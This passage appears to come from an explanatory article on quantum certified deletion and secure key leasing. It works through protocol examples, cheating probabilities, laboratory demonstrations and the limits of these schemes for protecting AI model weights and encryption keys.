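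5. To delete the secret instead, the holder measures every photon diagonally and sends back all the results as a certificate.
6. The verifier compares the results at the check positions with its own record and ignores the rest.

With six photons, an honest deletion might look like this:

| Position | Role | Encoding | Bit sent | Result of measuring diagonally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Message | Straight | 1 | Random |
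| 2 | Check | Diagonal | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Check | Diagonal | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Message | Straight | 0 | Random |
| 5 | Check | Diagonal | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | Message | Straight | 0 | Random |

The holder reports six bits, three of which match the verifier's record. The other three are noise, and the message bits 1, 0 and 0 no longer exist anywhere in the holder's equipment. Even if the verifier later publishes the list and the pad, the holder cannot calculate the mask.

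Suppose there are 100 check positions and the holder cheats by measuring every photon straight, hoping to read the secret once the list comes out. The holder learns all the message bits but nothing about the check bits, so each check answer is a guess with a half chance of being right. The chance of passing is 2^-100, or about 1 in 10^30. Real equipment makes mistakes, so an honest holder would often fail a test that allowed no wrong answers. If the verifier accepts up to five wrong answers in 100, the cheating holder's chance of passing rises to about 2^-74.

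A holder who cheats more cautiously might read only a few photons. If half of 200 positions are checks and the holder reads ten at random, the chance of passing is between 5 and 6 per cent. The holder then learns roughly five message bits, but these are useless because the hash makes the mask depend on all 100 message bits.

Broadbent and Islam prove that no other strategy does much better, even with unlimited computing power. Their proof uses a form of the uncertainty principle. For *s* message positions, the holder's uncertainty about the straight bits and about what a diagonal measurement would have shown must total at least *s* bits. Good answers at the randomly chosen check positions imply that the uncertainty about the diagonal measurement is small, so the uncertainty about the straight bits must be large.

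Xu and Takeuchi (2026), in *Error-tolerant secure key leasing for quantum decryption keys in public-key encryption*, found that this proof did not account for how much the data sent for error correction reveals about the message bits. With their repair, the verifier needs more photons. By a rough calculation, 6,000 photons, half of them used as checks, would protect a 256-bit content key even if 2 per cent of the results were wrong.

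### A certificate for a secret nobody has read

Broadbent and Islam's guarantee applies only if the verifier withholds the list until it has received the certificate. A holder that gets the list before deleting can measure the message positions straight and the check positions diagonally, which gives it both the secret and a perfect certificate. *Enhanced Security of Public Key Encryption with Certified Deletion* (2025) describes the same weakness in public-key versions, where a dishonest receiver can read the secret and still issue a valid certificate.

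This rules out certified deletion for a content key in daily use, but the method suits a spare key kept for emergencies. The verifier could send its share of a split key in this form and keep the list. In an emergency, the verifier would reveal the list so that the holder could recover the share. Otherwise, the holder would eventually delete the share and prove that it had never been read, which is impossible with a sealed container.

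The original scheme needs a quantum link between the two sides, and *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) adds that the information used to check certificates must stay secret. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* removes both restrictions. The client sends only ordinary messages, the server does the quantum work, and anybody can check the certificate. The client can also test whether the server has leaked the encrypted data to someone else, without destroying the data. But the security depends on the difficulty of learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving many linear equations whose answers contain small random errors. Cryptographers believe that even quantum computers cannot do this efficiently.

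### Leasing a decryption key

Secure key leasing applies to a key that the holder has to use. *Collusion-Resistant Quantum Secure Key Leasing Beyond Decryption* (2025) explains that key leasing takes away the ability to perform a task such as decryption, while certified deletion takes away access to data. The lessor lends the key, and the lessee borrows it.

Agrawal, Kitagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Public Key Encryption with Secure Key Leasing*, start with two ordinary key pairs. The lessee receives both private keys, dk₀ and dk₁, in a single quantum state:

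(|0⟩|dk₀⟩ + |1⟩|dk₁⟩)/√2.

The first qubit is a label showing which key follows. Anyone sending the lessee a message encrypts it twice, once with each public key. The lessee's quantum computer decrypts with both private keys at once. Both give the same message, so reading it doesn't reveal which key was used and doesn't disturb the state. This means the lessee can keep using the key. When the lease ends, the lessee returns the state, and the lessor tests whether it is still an equal combination of the two keys.

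A cheat could measure the state to get one of the keys, such as dk₀, as an ordinary string that can be copied and used forever. But the measurement collapses the state to |0⟩|dk₀⟩, which passes the lessor's test only half the time. Agrawal and colleagues prove that no practical attack on a single pair does noticeably better. They repeat the scheme in parallel, so that decryption requires a key from every pair. With 100 pairs, a cheat who measures every pair passes the test with probability 2^-100, as in the earlier example.

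In later versions the lessee destroys the key and sends a certificate made of ordinary bits. Suppose the two keys are 01 and 11. The lessee measures every qubit diagonally and reports the results, 1 for the label and 11 for the key. The lessor notes where the two keys differ, which is 10, and counts the positions where both 10 and the reported 11 have a 1. The label should be 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. Here the count is one, so the reported label is correct. A lessee who had already measured the key and found 01 would get a random label, and could not work out the right one without knowing the other key.

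The lessor can also do without quantum equipment. In *Quantum Key Leasing for PKE and FHE with a Classical Lessor* (Chardouvelis, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), the lessee creates the quantum key from ordinary instructions. *A Unified Approach to Quantum Key Leasing with a Classical Lessor* (Kitagawa, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends this to keys for digital signatures and for generating pseudorandom values. Its schemes stay secure even if the information the lessor uses to check the certificate leaks after the lessee has submitted a valid one. For a lessor that does have quantum equipment, *The Entire Quantum Computer on a Classical Leash* (2026) shows how to convert any public-key leasing scheme that has an efficient quantum test so that ending the lease takes only ordinary messages.

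| Scheme | What the holder gives up | Who needs quantum equipment | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* | An unread secret | Both sides | No limit on the holder's computing power |
| *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* | An unread secret | The holder | LWE is hard |
| Agrawal and colleagues | A decryption key | Both sides | Any secure public-key encryption |
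| Chardouvelis and colleagues | A decryption key | The holder | A stronger form of LWE hardness |
| Kitagawa and colleagues | A decryption, signing or pseudorandom key | The holder | LWE is hard, in the stronger form for decryption keys |
| Xu and Takeuchi | A decryption key, despite some noise | Both sides | Any secure public-key encryption |

All the leasing schemes for decryption keys assume that the lessee's computing power is limited, because a lessee with unlimited power could calculate the private keys from the public ones. A fleet of AI chips would need many leased keys, which would raise a further problem. Xu and Takeuchi note that under one earlier framework, several lessees could pool their keys and copy them. Later schemes prevent this.

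### Photons in the laboratory

*High-Dimensional Quantum Certified Deletion* (Hufnagel, Broadbent and Karimi, 2023) reports the first laboratory demonstration of certified deletion. The team encoded bits in the twist of a photon's wave instead of its polarisation. When each photon had two possible values, it carried 0.84 bits, and the receiver measured 0.96 per cent of the bits wrongly, well below the 11 per cent at which the method stops working. With eight possible values, each photon carried 1.85 bits, and the error rate was 7.2 per cent against a limit of 24.7 per cent.

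About 1,000 photons a second made it through the equipment, so the 6,000 photons for a content key would take six seconds. Sending a one-terabyte model the same way would take more than 250 years, because the mask has to be as long as the secret. The small size of a key, usually a problem for the verifier, is an advantage here. The natural solution for large files is hybrid encryption, in which a short key protects the file by ordinary means. *Hybrid Encryption with Certified Deletion in Preprocessing Model* (Dey and Safavi-Naini, 2026) adapts this method to certified deletion.

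The receiver in the Ottawa experiment could not store the photons, so it had to read or delete each one on arrival. Hufnagel and colleagues concede that deletion "may seem incomplete" without a quantum memory. They suggest that the sender could keep sending a key and the receiver could keep proving deletion until the receiver wants to use it. A verifier could supply an emergency spare key this way, provided the link still worked in an emergency.

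*Long-lived quantum memories with rare-earth ions doped in crystals* (2026) separates three measures of how long a quantum memory lasts, and reports of many hours refer to the first. It is how long the atoms in a crystal stay in step with one another, which sets an upper limit on the other two. A 2025 paper listed in *90%-Efficient Optical Storage in a Rare-Earth Crystal with a Low-Loss Impedance-Matched Cavity* (2026) reports more than 10 hours, and *Practical quantum tokens* (2026) cites up to 18. The second is how long the crystal can store an ordinary pulse of light, for which the record is about an hour. The third, the storage time for single photons, is the one that matters here, and researchers are only now approaching minutes.

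*Minute-Scale Photonic Quantum Memory* (2025) reports storing qubits for 5.6 seconds. Earlier photon memories had stored them for less than one second, but a spare key might have to last for years. The stored qubits matched the originals with 88 per cent fidelity, which corresponds to an error rate of about 12 per cent, slightly above the 11 per cent limit. The memory also returned only 8.2 per cent of the light. If a verifier accepted so many missing photons, a cheat with better equipment could read some of them and report them lost.

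Leasing is further from practical use. The lessee has to store the key and run a decryption program on it without disturbing it, and none of the leasing papers reports an experiment. Xu and Takeuchi describe all the earlier protocols as prone to errors, and think the versions with an ordinary lessor require a calculation that would be hard for current experiments. Their own example tolerates corruption in about 2 per cent of the key's parts when the lessee deletes it. Tolerating more errors can be unsafe. If the sender encrypted the same one-bit message under every part of the key, and the lessor forgave one wrong answer, a dishonest lessee could keep one part, delete the rest and still read every future message.

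### After the weights are decrypted

The main limit on using these schemes for AI models would remain even with better hardware. In the security test that Agrawal and colleagues define, the attacker returns the key before seeing the encrypted message. The guarantee therefore covers files that reach the holder after the lease ends, but not anything the holder could have decrypted earlier.

Suppose a verifier leases a holder a quantum wrapping key from January to June. In March the holder uses it to unwrap the content key for a model. The content key, a 32-byte string, and the terabyte of weights it decrypts are both ordinary data that can be copied. In June the holder destroys the leased key and produces a valid certificate. If the developer encrypts an improved model in July, the holder cannot unwrap its content key. But the holder may have saved the March content key or the weights, and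 the certificate would look the same either way. To prevent this, the AI chips would have to keep both from the holder, so the scheme would have all the weaknesses of protected hardware.

A valid certificate also doesn't show that whoever created the key can no longer decrypt. In the scheme of Agrawal and colleagues, the lessor tests the returned state using both private keys, so it can decrypt everything. The lessor in Chardouvelis and colleagues' scheme can also decrypt with an ordinary computer. If the holder under inspection is also the lessor, it can prove that its own data centre has given up the quantum key while keeping the ordinary version elsewhere. If the verifier is the lessor, it could read the holder's weights whenever it obtained the encrypted files. The parties could avoid both problems by splitting the content key into two strings and wrapping only the verifier's string with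 the leased key. The holder would lose access to newly wrapped strings when the lease ended, and the verifier would never have the holder's string. The machine that combined the strings would still have access to the whole content key.

Leased keys would be more useful against thieves. An honest owner wants to know if someone has copied a key, but Microsoft could not tell this from its stolen signing key. Chardouvelis and colleagues point out that researchers have applied the same ideas to detecting break-ins, since a thief cannot copy an unknown quantum key and leave the original intact. A thief inside the system could still use the key there and take the decrypted weights.

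In theory, a developer could avoid ordinary weights by leasing the model as a quantum program. Secure software leasing is an older proposal for doing this, but according to Kitagawa and colleagues, the general version that resists fully dishonest users relies on program obfuscation. The lessee would also have to run the model on a quantum computer. At one qubit per bit, a one-terabyte model would need eight trillion qubits, not counting extra qubits for error correction. The lessee could still record the model's answers, train an ordinary model to imitate it, and keep that model after the lease ended.
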